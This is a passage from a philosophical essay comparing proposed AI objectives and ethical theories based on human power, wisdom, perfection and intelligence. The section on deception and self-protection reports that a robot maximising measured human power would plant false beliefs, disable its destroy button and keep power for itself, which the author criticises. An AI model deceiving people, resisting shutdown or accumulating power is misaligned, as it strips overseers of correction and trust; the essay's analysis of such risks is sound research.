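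The value *ζ* = 2 does not follow from the axioms. Heitzig and Potham suggest that if nature picks one of *k* outcomes at random, a person should have −log₂ *k* bits of power, the negative of what she would have if she could choose freely. This holds only if *ζ* = 2, but the symmetry gives little reason to care about reliability to that particular degree.

They also require every state to belong to at least one goal. This means some goal is always met already, which adds 1 to the sum, so no one's power can fall below zero. The table and several of their own examples leave this out.

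Goal-attainment power and empowerment often agree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues randomly generated 50,000 situations in which a person takes one action and every outcome is a possible goal. With *ζ* = 1, the two measures agreed on which of two situations was better roughly four times in five. These situations favour agreement because they contain no useless switches or swapped labels.

### Everyone's power at one moment

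The score for a whole group is

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*), over all the people

where the inequality parameter *ξ* (xi) is greater than 0. With *ξ* = 1, someone who can reach any one of *n* goals for certain adds 1/*n* to the sum, so people with few options account for most of it. The larger the sum, the lower the score.

If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1 and the score is 0. If one has 10 bits and the other has none, the sum is 1/1,024 + 1 and the score is about −0.001. The score is slightly lower even though the group's total has risen from 2 bits to 10.

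Heitzig and Potham (2025) present an earlier version of the theory in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Under that version, when *ξ* = 1, taking one option from someone who has 100 is acceptable if it gives two more to someone else who has 100, or five more to someone who has 200.

The measure gives special protection to a person's last choice. Suppose several people have 1 bit each. If one of them loses her only choice, her term rises from ½ to 1. No gain to one other person can make up for this, because that person's term can only fall from ½ towards 0. Gains to two others can make up for it if each ends up with more than 2 bits. In general, the measure protects her against gains to at most 2^*ξ* − 1 others who also start with 1 bit. To protect her against gains to a thousand others, *ξ* must be about 10.

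The score does not guarantee anyone a last choice. If one person has 1 bit of power and another has none, the score rises when the first loses her bit and the second gains more than 1, whatever the value of *ξ*. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it on the grounds that everyone has some minimal rights. A defender of rights could reply that a minimal right should not disappear because somebody else would use the choice better.

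The formula follows from axioms similar to those for one person, plus some about fairness. The score must not depend on who has which amount of power. Adding someone with unlimited power to the group must not change the score, because it measures disempowerment. The proof also uses one of two further conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one improves the score, and the second is that some losses to one person outweigh any gain to another who started out equally powerful.

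The earlier axioms imply aversion to inequality even without these two further conditions. Before using those conditions, the proof narrows the possible formulas to three types. In two of these, a person's contribution grows without limit as her power grows, so adding someone with unlimited power would change the score. The harmless-looking axiom about unlimited power rules out both, leaving only the type that is averse to inequality.

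### Power over time and under uncertainty

The last formula combines the group's scores at different times and in different possible futures:

*L* = −log₂ of the average, over possible futures, of (Σ *γ*ᵣᵘ 2^(−*ηP*ᵤ))^*ρ*

*P*ᵤ is the group's score *u* steps from now, and *γ*ᵣ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later power. The parameters *η* (eta) and *ρ* (rho) set how strongly the formula penalises both unevenness over time and uncertainty.

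Suppose *η* and *ρ* are both 1 and later power counts in full. If the group scores 2 at each of two moments, the sum is ¼ + ¼, which gives 1 bit. If it scores 1 and then 3, the sum is ½ + ⅛, which gives 0.68 bits. Over a single moment, a guaranteed score of 2 gives 2 bits, while an even chance of 1 or 3 gives 1.68 bits.

The axioms leave more choice here. They allow three types of formula for combining people's power across moments and three for combining it across possible futures. In each case, one type rewards unevenness, one is unaffected by it and one penalises it. Heitzig and Potham choose the type that penalises it because they want the robot to keep people's power steady and certain.

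| Level | What the axioms establish | What Heitzig and Potham choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of reaching a goal | It can be worked out step by step | A plain average, and the discount *γ*ₕ |
| One person's power | The logarithm of a sum of *C*^*ζ*, with *ζ* > 1 | *ζ* = 2 as the natural value |
| Everyone's power now | The formula for *P* | How large *ξ* should be |
| Power over time | One of three types, with later power counting for less | The type that penalises unevenness, *η* and *γ*ᵣ |
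| Power under uncertainty | One of three types | The type that penalises uncertainty, and *ρ* |

Some of these choices are made for convenience. For example, with *ρ* = 1, a computer can work out *L* one step at a time.

The higher an act scores, the more likely the robot is to choose it. A further parameter, *β*ᵣ, determines how strongly the robot favours higher-scoring acts. If *β*ᵣ is 5, an act that scores one bit higher than another is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham want some randomness in the choice because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and always choosing the highest-scoring act could damage those. The drawback is that the robot sometimes chooses an act that it rates as worse.

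### Premises a critic can reject

A proof from axioms shows what someone must accept to accept the formula. Several of these axioms are moral premises that someone who cares about people's ability to reach their goals could reasonably reject.

One problem is that the measure counts all goals equally. If every setting on the prisoner's lamp is a possible goal, the lamp adds far more to her measured power than an unlocked door would. Heitzig and Potham recognise that the list of goals can distort the measure if some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest making every possible state a goal, which leaves the designer less discretion, but the lamp would still count for more than the door. They also mention weighting goals by how likely people are to have them. This could help the prisoner, since few people care about one exact level of brightness, but the robot would then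 need beliefs about what people want.

If the most powerful person gains power and nobody else loses any, the change always counts as an improvement, however small. People who object to wide gaps in power as such will disagree. The measure does reflect the harm a powerful person might do to other people's chances, but only to the extent that the robot expects it. A landlord who could evict all his tenants but probably won't reduces their measured power only a little.

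The order of the levels matters too. The robot compares people at each moment separately, so two people who take turns being more powerful score the same as two people of whom one is always more powerful. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that combines each person's power over her lifetime before comparing people, and taking turns can then score better. They don't use it, mostly for pragmatic reasons.

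They also assume that later power counts for less. With *γ*ᵣ = 0.99, power 500 steps from now counts less than 1 per cent as much as power today. Whether this is troubling depends on how long a step is, but a critic may deny that people matter less because they live later.

A more basic problem is that adding a person always lowers the score, however powerful she is, because each person adds a positive term to the sum. Two people with 1 bit of power each give a score of 0, and three give −0.58. This does no harm if the group is fixed, but if people who die or are never born drop out of the sum, the robot has a reason to prefer a smaller population. Heitzig and Potham say only that questions of population ethics are likely to arise in very large settings.

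Even someone who accepts every axiom has agreed only on how to measure power. They could still deny that a robot, or anyone else, ought to make this figure large.

### Menus, confirmations and commitments

Heitzig and Potham work out how a robot with this aim would behave in simple situations. In one, it decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. Each of *k* options leads to a different goal. The person picks the one she wants with probability

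*p* = *e*^*β* / (*e*^*β* + *k* − 1)

where a larger *β* means fewer mistakes. Her power is log₂ (*k* × *p*^*ζ*). A longer menu therefore puts more goals within reach but lowers the chance of picking the right one. To find the best length, we take the logarithm of *k* × *p*^*ζ* and set its slope in *k* to zero:

1/*k* = *ζ* / (*e*^*β* + *k* − 1), so *k* = (*e*^*β* − 1) / (*ζ* − 1)

If someone makes the right choice between two options 90 per cent of the time, then *e*^*β* = 9. With *ζ* = 2, the best menu for that person has eight options.

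| Options offered | Chance of picking the one she wants | Her power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 90% | 0.70 bits |
| 4 | 75% | 1.17 bits |
| 8 | 56% | 1.34 bits |
| 16 | 38% | 1.17 bits |
| 32 | 23% | 0.70 bits |

A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could. This robot stops at eight, which still seems too many, since the person gets the wrong thing 44 per cent of the time. More generally, with *ζ* = 2, the best menu gives anyone who is fairly careful what she wants only about half the time. Raising *ζ* to 10 would increase this to about 90 per cent for a very careful person. The formula also leaves out the effort of choosing and the blame for a bad choice, which were Dworkin's main concerns.

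Helping a person make fewer mistakes can increase her power more than changing her options. If she learned to choose correctly between two options 99 per cent of the time, the same eight options would give her 2.80 bits instead of 1.34. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to teach people useful skills for this reason, though they have not analysed this formally.

The robot may also ask a person to confirm a command. Suppose she wants it to do either A or B and says the wrong one a tenth of the time. It can require her to give the same command *k* times in a row, which means asking back *k* − 1 times, and start again if her answers differ. More repetitions make it less likely that the robot will act on a mistake, but they take time. If *γ*ₕ is 0.99, her chance of getting what she wants, reduced for delay, is 0.891 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two. The robot therefore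 asks back once. (The 2025 formula did not discount the final, successful round, and so it favoured asking back twice.)

If people make more mistakes, the robot at first asks them more often to confirm their commands. Beyond a certain point it asks less, because people then too often fail to confirm a correct command. It always obeys in the end, since otherwise the person could never reach the goal. A robot that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask at all, because empowerment does not account for mistakes.

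The measure also gives a robot reasons to tell people in advance what it will do. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a person who wants the robot to do A or B and has two buttons to press. The figures here assume that *ζ* is 2 and that she makes no mistakes.

- If the robot simply does A, one goal is certain, and she has 0 bits.
- If it plans to respond to the buttons but doesn't tell her how, she has to guess. She reaches either goal half the time, which gives her −1 bit.
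- If it labels the buttons and binds itself to follow the labels, she has 1 bit.

So unlabelled buttons are worse for her than no buttons. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result for one person who makes no mistakes and a robot that always takes the best act. Such a robot can never do better than to commit itself to what it would have done anyway. But in the 2025 version, the robot assumes that people expect the worst act it has not ruled out. Its designers chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not because it is realistic.

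For similar reasons, the robot would tend to follow social norms that help people reach their goals. If it expects people to drive on the right because they expect others to, it will avoid most collisions by driving on the right too.

### Dividing resources

A robot dividing a resource between two people usually prefers equal shares. Suppose there are ten units, each unit gives whoever receives it 1 bit of power, and *ξ* is 1. Equal shares score 4, a split of seven and three scores 2.9, and giving everything to one person scores slightly below 0.

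The exception is a resource that is worth much more in large amounts. Heitzig and Potham give the example of one unit to divide, where a share of *m* gives a person *m*² bits. Splitting the unit equally between two people gives each only a quarter of a bit, and the score is higher if one person gets the whole unit. A robot might therefore give one person all of a scarce resource, such as expensive training that is useless if left half finished.

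Sen's disabled man does better under this measure than under the three rules that Sen criticised. Suppose each unit gives him half a bit of power and gives the other man a full bit. With ten units and *ξ* = 1, the best division gives the disabled man six units and the other man four, so they have 3 and 4 bits respectively. His cheerfulness does not affect this division. A larger *ξ* would give him still more units, bringing their power closer together.

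### Deception, self-protection and the robot's own power

Heitzig and Potham point out several kinds of behaviour that people may not want. One is that the robot may give people false beliefs about each other. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people each decide whether to insist or give way, and their chances of reaching their goals are as follows:

- If both insist, each has a chance of 1/6.
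- If only one insists, she is certain to succeed and the other has a chance of 1/3.
- If both give way, each has a chance of 3/4.

Each person does best by giving way if she expects the other to insist, and by insisting if she expects the other to give way. If their expectations are correct, one insists and the other gives way, and the group scores −3.3 (with *ζ* = 2 and *ξ* = 1). If the robot convinces each that the other will insist, both give way, and the score rises to −1.8. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs. The penalty would have to come from outside the measure, because by the measure the deception helps both people on average.

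The robot also has a reason to prevent people from destroying it. Suppose it has a pause button and a destroy button, and can disable either. A working button gives the person another option, but she loses the robot's help for a while if she pauses it and permanently if she destroys it. In most cases, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working.

In one calculation, the robot's help raises the number of goals a person can reach from 90 to 100. The robot then leaves the pause button working only if the chance that she presses it at any given step is below about one in eleven. (The theorem states these amounts in bits, but its proof treats them as numbers of goals.) The more useful the robot estimates its help to be, the smaller this chance has to be. The 2025 paper gives a similar example in which a person with 100 reachable goals might take a pill that puts her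 in a permanent coma. A robot with *γ*ᵣ = 0.99 would let her have the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any given step was below about one in a million.

Finally, the robot may gain more power than it gives. Heitzig and Potham imagine boxes of labelled switches, where each switch controls some feature of the world. Only the robot can open the boxes, and it can read all the labels, but people can read fewer than half. It hands over the switches they can read and keeps the rest, because passing on switches that are useless to people would delay opening the next box. The formula doesn't include the robot's own power, so it doesn't discourage the robot from keeping them.

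Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases people's measured power. But this defence works only if the measure and the robot's model of the world are both accurate. People want a destroy button mainly for cases in which one of them is wrong, and a robot that overestimates its own usefulness has more reason to disable the button. One remedy Heitzig and Potham propose is to have the robot assume there is a small risk that it will break down or turn against people, which would give it a reason not to make them too dependent on it.

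### The gridworld experiment

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in one small simulation. A robot and a simulated person moved around a grid. The person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door that she could not open. The robot did not know which square she wanted to reach and treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned a model of how she would move for each goal, then learned by trial and error to increase her power, with *ζ* = 2 and *ξ* = 1.

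In each of five training runs with different random starting conditions, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the person's way. It did so because this let the person reach squares that had been closed to her, although nobody had rewarded the robot for any of these steps.

The experiment shows little more than that a computer can learn from this objective in a very simple case, and that the result looks like help. All five runs succeeded, but they used the same map, and five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55 per cent. The experiment involved only one person, so it didn't test the rules for sharing power between people. It also didn't test confirmations, commitments or menus, or compare the measure with any other. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment might well have unlocked the same door, since unlocking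 it puts more squares within her reach.

Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on estimating the measures in larger settings and testing the approach empirically, but it does not seem to have appeared yet. The follow-up by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, dated November 2026, is mainly theoretical. They do not claim that goal-attainment power is a safe objective by itself, and they mention another manuscript on how a robot could raise its score by influencing which goals are on its list.

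They do suggest monitoring people's power in systems already in use by comparing how often users achieve what they are trying to do with how often they would achieve it by chance. This would require recording what each user was trying to do, which Heitzig and Potham designed their robot not to need.

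## Greater intelligence or wisdom as the aim

Heitzig and Potham's robot would teach people skills only so that they could reach more goals. Some writers instead think improving a mind is good in itself, whatever that mind then does.

### Bell's "Wisdomism"

Bell (1989) gives the most direct version in an essay for *Extropy*, a magazine about using technology to overcome human limits. Under his theory, "Wisdomism", a good act is one that maximises the agent's own wisdom. He defines wisdom as the power to process information, which includes reasoning, creativity, memory and flexibility.

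Bell has two arguments for this. First, like Aristotle, he looks for the human good in what is unique to humans, which he thinks is how well our brains process information. Second, he starts from ethical egoism, the view that each person ought to act in her own interest. In his view, a person is an "information construct", a particular set of memories and ways of thinking. If she moved these to a computer, she would still exist, so her real interest lies in them and not in her body.

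Neither argument is strong. Humans are also uniquely good at making weapons, but nobody concludes from this that we should make as many as possible. The argument from egoism gives a person a reason to preserve her memories and ways of thinking, but no obvious reason to enlarge them.

Bell suggests a formula:

total wisdom = knowledge × intelligence × duration × probability

Knowledge is the amount of information in a system, and intelligence is how efficiently the system processes it. Bell doesn't explain the probability, but it seems to be the chance that the system survives. Suppose a woman has 100 units of knowledge, an efficiency of 2, and a 90 per cent chance of living another 30 years. Her total is 100 × 2 × 30 × 0.9 = 5,400. A course that adds 10 units of knowledge would raise the total to 5,940. A drug that raises her efficiency to 2.5 but lowers her chance of survival to 70 per cent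 would reduce the total to 5,250, so she should take the course and refuse the drug.

Bell hopes that brain science will one day measure these quantities exactly, and that "is" will then imply "ought". But from an exact figure the woman would learn only how to become wiser, not why she should. Until such measurements are possible, Bell recommends rules of thumb, such as avoiding death, telling the truth and mostly pursuing one's own interests.

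### When everyone's wisdom counts

Bell's theory is not entirely selfish, because it also counts other people and systems that share the agent's information construct, much as a mother's genes survive in her children. He gives no rule for partial sharing, but we can extend the comparison with genes and count each person in proportion to how much of the construct she shares.

Suppose a teacher can spend an evening studying, which adds 30 units to her own wisdom, or teaching three pupils, which adds 20 units to each of theirs. If everyone's wisdom counts equally, she should teach, since 60 is more than 30. If only her own construct counts and each pupil shares a third of it, teaching is worth 20, so she should study. But if she teaches them to think as she does, so that they share two thirds of it, teaching is worth 40, so she should teach. Bell's version therefore gives her a reason to make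 her pupils adopt her opinions, which most people don't want teachers to do.

Counting everyone's wisdom also supports Bell's rules of thumb more firmly. He argues against lying because false information makes people worse at processing information. A lie to a stranger mainly harms the stranger's mind, so his argument applies directly only if the stranger's wisdom counts.

However, counting all wisdom makes one of Bell's own hard cases harder. He imagines a super-wise computer that needs so much power that a whole city must go without electricity. In his theory the computer has a claim on people only if it shares much of their wisdom, but if all wisdom counts, it has a claim however alien it is. Bell replies that moral theories are supposed to change our behaviour, and that environmentalists already make sacrifices for complex systems they feel akin to. This is true of some environmentalists,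 but many would say they want to protect animals that can suffer, or places that people love.

### Hurka on knowledge and achievement

Bell measures knowledge by its amount, so memorising a telephone directory would count as a large gain. Hurka (1993), in *Perfectionism*, offers a more discriminating measure. Perfectionism is the view that certain states of people, such as knowledge and achievement, are good apart from any pleasure they bring, and that the right act is the one that most promotes them. Hurka starts from what is essential to human beings, rather than what is unique to them. One essential capacity is rationality, which people use both to form beliefs and to pursue aims. Hurka (2024), a series of lectures, still emphasised the parallels between knowledge and achievement.

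His measure of quality considers only the form of a belief or aim, not its subject. It has two parts:

- *Extent* is how much of the world the belief or aim covers, in space, time and the number of things involved. A law about all falling bodies has more extent than a fact about one apple.
- *Organisation* is how far beliefs and aims form a hierarchy, in which some explain or serve others.

A simple scoring rule illustrates organisation by giving each belief one point, plus one for every belief below it that it helps to explain. Seven unrelated facts about plants score 7. A gardener who knows one principle that explains two rules, each of which explains two facts, also has seven beliefs, but they score 17, with 7 for the principle, 3 for each rule and 1 for each fact. The same rule applies to aims, so seven unrelated errands score 7, while a plan with one main aim, two stages and four daily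 tasks scores 17. This is why Hurka's measure ranks complex and difficult activities, including games, above simple ones.

The measure explains why understanding seems better than trivia, but because it ignores the subject, it would give a very high score to a long, intricate plan to poison a city's reservoirs. Hurka can answer that the right act promotes everybody's perfection, so the poisoner's achievement counts for little against the lives he would end. But Hurka still has to say that the planning itself was good, though outweighed by the deaths, and many people would deny that it was good at all.

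John Rawls made a related claim about motivation in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to his "Aristotelian Principle", people generally enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more as the ability grows or becomes more complex. Someone who plays both chess and draughts well will usually prefer chess. The principle gives a helper a reason to develop people's minds even if only enjoyment matters, but it doesn't make complex activities better in themselves. Rawls imagines a man who is clever enough to earn a living by solving mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks. Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for this man, whereas a perfectionist would have to say that he is wasting his life.

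Perfectionists often argue that their theory explains why many different things are good for us. Von Kriegstein disputes this argument in *Perfection and Success*. He describes two familiar objections, that the theory struggles to explain why pleasure is good and that it may count developing seemingly worthless capacities as good. He adds that it doesn't even explain the value of knowledge. Suppose a traveller reasons perfectly from a map with a misprint and arrives in the wrong town. She has used her rationality as well as she would have with an accurate map, yet she has a false belief and a failed plan. If only the use of her capacities matters, a true belief and a successful plan would have added nothing.

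A perfectionist can accept this conclusion, adjust the theory, or add other goods to it. Hurka later added pleasure as a separate good. Von Kriegstein points out that each response weakens the argument that perfectionism explains everything on the list, though not the case of anyone who values human capacities for independent reasons. The conclusion may be easier to accept than it looks when judging a helper, because he can improve how the traveller reasons but can't guarantee that every map she buys will be accurate.

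Perfectionism also raises the worry that a government that wanted cleverer citizens might force them to study. Hurka (2021), in an encyclopedia entry also called *Perfectionism*, replies that this largely depends on which states the theory counts as good. If directing one's own life is one of them, compulsion takes away something good by the theory's own standard.

### Organised complexity

In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye want an ethics that could apply to people, robots, extraterrestrials, symphonies and planets, and they drop the requirement that anyone be able to think or act. They base this ethics on organised complexity. An object has more organised complexity, and so more value, the more computation it takes to produce it from its shortest description.

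The measure comes from the physicist Charles Bennett. We first translate an object into a string of zeros and ones, *s*. The length of the shortest program that prints *s* is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of *s*. The time this program takes to run is the *logical depth* of *s*.

| String | Shortest program | Running time | Logical depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A million zeros | Short | Short | Low |
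| A million random digits | Long, because it has to contain the digits | Short | Low |
| The first million digits of π | Short | Long | High |

Depth avoids the problem with Bell's measure, because random information takes up a lot of space but has little depth. Vidal and Delahaye derive three duties from depth: to preserve organised complexity, to increase it, and to support whatever preserves and increases it. A mathematician who proves a theorem increases organised complexity, and people who fund libraries help to preserve her proof.

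On this view, teaching the traveller is good because it makes her mind richer in structure, and rescuing the last copy of a novel is good for the same kind of reason. Suppose a fire breaks out in an archive and a helper can save either the caretaker or a thousand unique manuscripts. Most people would save the caretaker without needing to compare their depth. Vidal and Delahaye say that a human being's depth is clearly very high, but they do not compare it with that of a thousand manuscripts, and no program can calculate depth in general.

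A machine that only printed more digits of π would also keep producing deeper strings. Vidal and Delahaye could reply that the digits are not worth storing because computers can quickly regenerate them, as they say of tables of prime numbers. But that reply depends on how useful the digits are, which is not part of the definition of depth.

They also list several ways to add up complexity across people or things, and anyone who wants to increase everyone's intelligence must also choose one. Suppose Ann has 10 units of intelligence and Ben has 4, and a helper can either raise Ann to 20 or raise Ben to 9.

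| What the helper maximises | Raise Ann | Raise Ben | Better act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sum | 24 | 19 | Raise Ann |
| The lowest score | 4 | 9 | Raise Ben |
| The highest score | 20 | 10 | Raise Ann |
| The product | 80 | 90 | Raise Ben |

Another option is to measure the depth of everything together, so that duplicates add almost nothing. Teaching a theorem to a thousand pupils would then add little more than teaching it to one. Vidal and Delahaye don't choose between these rules, and note that utilitarians face the same question about happiness.

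### Test scores and a universal measure

If a good act makes people more intelligent, we need to know what would count as an increase. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reports that IQ tests give stable results and predict academic performance well. But an IQ score only compares a person with a group, and test designers set the group's average at 100. If a helper made everyone equally more intelligent, the average would still be 100 after the next revision of the test.

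A test score is also only a proxy for intelligence, so it can rise when intelligence doesn't. Legg and Hutter mention that a computer with a few specialised programs for typical test questions could get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else. Similarly, a tutor who drilled her pupils on number sequences might improve their scores more than their intelligence.

Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure that would apply to any person, animal or machine. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. The intelligence of an agent *π* is

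Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), over all environments *μ* in *E*

- *E* contains every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe, as long as its rewards add up to no more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment *μ*.
- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of its shortest description.

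Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simple environments matter far more than complex ones. Legg and Hutter choose these weights to reward agents that prefer the simplest explanation of what they observe. The invented example below uses three environments and unrealistically short descriptions.

| Environment | Bits | Weight | Generalist's reward | Chess program's reward |
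| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alternate between two buttons | 4 | 1/16 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Find the way out of a small maze | 6 | 1/64 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Win at chess | 12 | 1/4,096 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.069** | **0.0002** |

The generalist scores about 280 times as much as the chess program, although it can't play chess. Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They are unsure how well people would do, since much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

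Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates it by generating random programs, treating each as an environment and averaging the agent's rewards. Short programs turn up more often, so simple environments automatically count for more. The result depends on the programming language, since a description that is short in one language can be long in another. No language is standard, and Legg and Veness warn that the choice can significantly affect the scores of ordinary agents. A helper who wanted to raise people's scores would first have to decide which kinds of problem should count as simple.

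Even a perfect version of either measure would not tell us what is morally good. Test designers choose questions that distinguish between people and predict how well they will do at school or work, and a swindler may need the same skills. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the environment determines the reward and can give it for anything. An agent that learns to flood villages scores as well as one that learns to drain them if the rewards are the same. Legg and Hutter say that consciousness and emotion matter for their purposes only if they affect performance. This is reasonable for engineers building capable machines, but a moral theory that adopted this measure would leave out suffering that didn't affect performance.

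### A cleverer wrongdoer

A course in planning might make a burglar better at burglary. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives a general reason to expect such cases. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and argues for the *orthogonality thesis*, that how intelligent a being is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. For example, a superintelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on an island.

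Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent being might not discover what is right and want to do it. He says that understanding what is right may not be enough to make someone want to do it. Even if it is, a being could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it needs to understand moral truths. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could be very good at arranging to have all his pains on Tuesdays.

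Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, mainly artificial ones, and leaves open whether more able people usually behave better. Some evidence about education is encouraging. The economists Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti found in 2004 that more schooling made Americans less likely to go to prison. But schooling also raises wages, so the effect may have little to do with intelligence.

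Even if most people improved, a few exceptions could do great harm, as Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), a paper on drugs and other biomedical ways to improve thinking. Killing many people is much easier than saving as many, and scientific progress gives more and more people the means to kill on that scale. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if he knew how to make one. The chance that at least one person would do it is about 0.1 per cent if a thousand people know how, and about 63 per cent if a million do. Persson and Savulescu conclude that people urgently need to become morally better as well as cleverer, if necessary by biomedical means.

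The bioethicist John Harris replied that better thinking is one of the main ways to become morally better, because prejudices such as racism rest partly on false beliefs. Elizabeth Fenton pointed out that slowing cognitive enhancement could delay the science that moral enhancement would need. Both replies have some merit, but neither removes the risk from the few people who understand the facts and still want to do harm.

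Someone who wants to maximise everyone's intelligence can condemn the virus because it would destroy so many minds. She would find it harder to condemn the burglar, since his victims may be as intelligent after the burglary as before. She could define wisdom to include wanting the right things, which is closer to the everyday meaning than Bell's definition. But she would then need a separate account of which things are right to want, and that account would contain most of the moral theory.

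### Misery and pain

Suppose a pill improves a woman's understanding but leaves her miserable for life. On some scale, her understanding rises from 10 to 15 and her happiness falls from 5 to −5. If only understanding matters, giving her the pill is good. If happiness also counts and we can add the two, giving it to her is bad, because her total falls from 15 to 10.

Hurka (2019) discusses a third possibility he calls a hybrid theory. Knowledge and a subjective state such as pleasure may have little or no value separately, but significant value when the same person has both. The woman's new understanding would then be worth very little, because she takes no pleasure in it. The theory fits her case well, but it also implies that a miserable scientist benefits very little from her own discoveries, however much she understands. People who think understanding has some value even to an unhappy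 person will prefer to value understanding and pleasure separately and add the two values.

Rawls's principle suggests that such conflicts are unusual, because people tend to enjoy using their abilities. But this is only a tendency, so a helper who knows that this pill causes misery can't rely on it.

Pain without any loss of intelligence is a harder case for these theories. If a dentist drills without an anaesthetic to save a few minutes, his patient may be exactly as intelligent an hour later as he was before. A defender can say that nobody thinks well in agony, and that fear may keep the patient from seeing a dentist again. Vidal and Delahaye similarly treat hurting people as bad because it makes them less effective and damages their structure. These effects are real but seem far too small to explain why the dentist acted wrongly. The patient would have reasoned no better if he had spent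 that hour asleep, and nobody would have wronged him.

Bell responds by giving emotions little weight. He compares them to drugs we are dependent on, and hopes that we may one day overcome them. Few people in pain will accept this. It is more plausible to treat pain as bad in itself, as Hurka's later theory can. We then have to weigh intelligence against other goods. Hedonists go further and deny that intelligence is good in itself.

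### Do more intelligent people matter more?

Someone can want people to be more intelligent without thinking that intelligent people matter more. A doctor wants her patients to be healthy, but she doesn't think healthy people's lives count for more, and she usually treats the sickest first. Similarly, a teacher can value intelligence and give most of her time to the pupils who find learning hardest.

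The difference is harder to maintain when lives are at stake. Suppose three people are in a sinking boat and a rescuer can save only one. One has 30 units of intelligence on some scale, another has 10, and the third, who has a severe cognitive disability, has 1. Teaching any of them an extra unit would be equally good. But if the aim is the largest total, the rescuer must save the person with 30 units, because that person's death would reduce the total most. The theory doesn't include the claim that this person matters more, but it leads to the same verdict because, under it, people have value only for the intelligence they contain.

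Vidal and Delahaye acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that a strict application of their theory would at first sight give a genius more value than an average person. They still recommend equal rights, as the solution most compatible with democracy and therefore with the efficiency of society as a whole. This makes equality depend on its results. They say we should prefer totalitarian societies if those turned out to be better at preserving and creating complexity, though they believe the opposite is true.

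To avoid this, we need a separate account of *moral standing*, the status of a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Philosophers have long debated whether moral standing depends on cognitive ability, mainly by considering infants, animals and people with severe cognitive disabilities.

Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. If a pig's lower intelligence justified ignoring its pain, it would also justify ignoring the pain of an infant or a severely disabled adult who can reason no better than the pig. Since almost nobody accepts that, intelligence can't be what makes pain matter. But Singer thinks it is generally worse to kill a being that is aware of itself and has plans for the future, so cognitive ability still affects how bad a death is.

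Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), divides beings by a threshold of mental capacity. Everyone above it deserves equal respect, and killing a dull person is as wrong as killing a brilliant one. Below it, how wrong a killing is depends on how much good the being would lose and how closely its present mind connects with its future. This view protects the average passenger in the boat, but not necessarily the disabled one. It is also hard to explain why differences in ability should matter below the threshold but not above it. Rawls, who based equality on a minimal capacity for moral thought, compared having that capacity to being inside a circle, where points near the centre are no more inside than points near the edge. The comparison shows that a threshold is coherent, but not why it should be set at one level rather than another.

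Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, rejects the whole approach. She argues that people like Sesha have full moral standing because of their place in human relationships, starting with being some mother's child. She also objects that philosophers who compare disabled people with animals often know very little about the people they describe. McMahan replies that a relationship gives special reasons to the people in it, such as Sesha's parents, but doesn't explain why a stranger should give her more weight than an animal with similar abilities. Kittay can answer that strangers have to respect what Sesha is to others, and that being someone's child in this sense doesn't depend on whether anyone cares for her. I find that answer more convincing as a reason for strangers to support parents and carers than as a complete account of Sesha's own standing.

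None of these philosophers would let the rescuer decide by comparing intelligence scores alone. Someone can, without contradiction, want everyone to be more intelligent and also accept Singer's equal consideration, McMahan's threshold or Kittay's view, as long as she doesn't treat total intelligence as the only thing that matters.

Even if everyone has equal standing, the aim of raising intelligence offers little to people whose intelligence nobody can raise. Sesha loves music, but a carer who plays it for her may not change what she can understand. If only intelligence counted, the carer would then be doing almost no good. Playing her music would count as good under Nussbaum's list, which includes play, emotional attachment and the use of the senses.

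## Whether a complex world is a reason to judge by ability

A carer can tell within minutes whether music pleases Sesha, but many acts have effects that nobody will see for years. Someone who teaches a child to read can't know which books she will need or what she will want from them. Such ignorance is a common reason for judging acts by people's abilities instead of their happiness. In steps, the argument runs:

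1. People will meet more situations, and form more goals, than anyone can foresee.
2. Ability helps in most of those situations and with most of those goals.
3. A helper can therefore predict an act's effect on people's abilities more reliably than its effect on their welfare.
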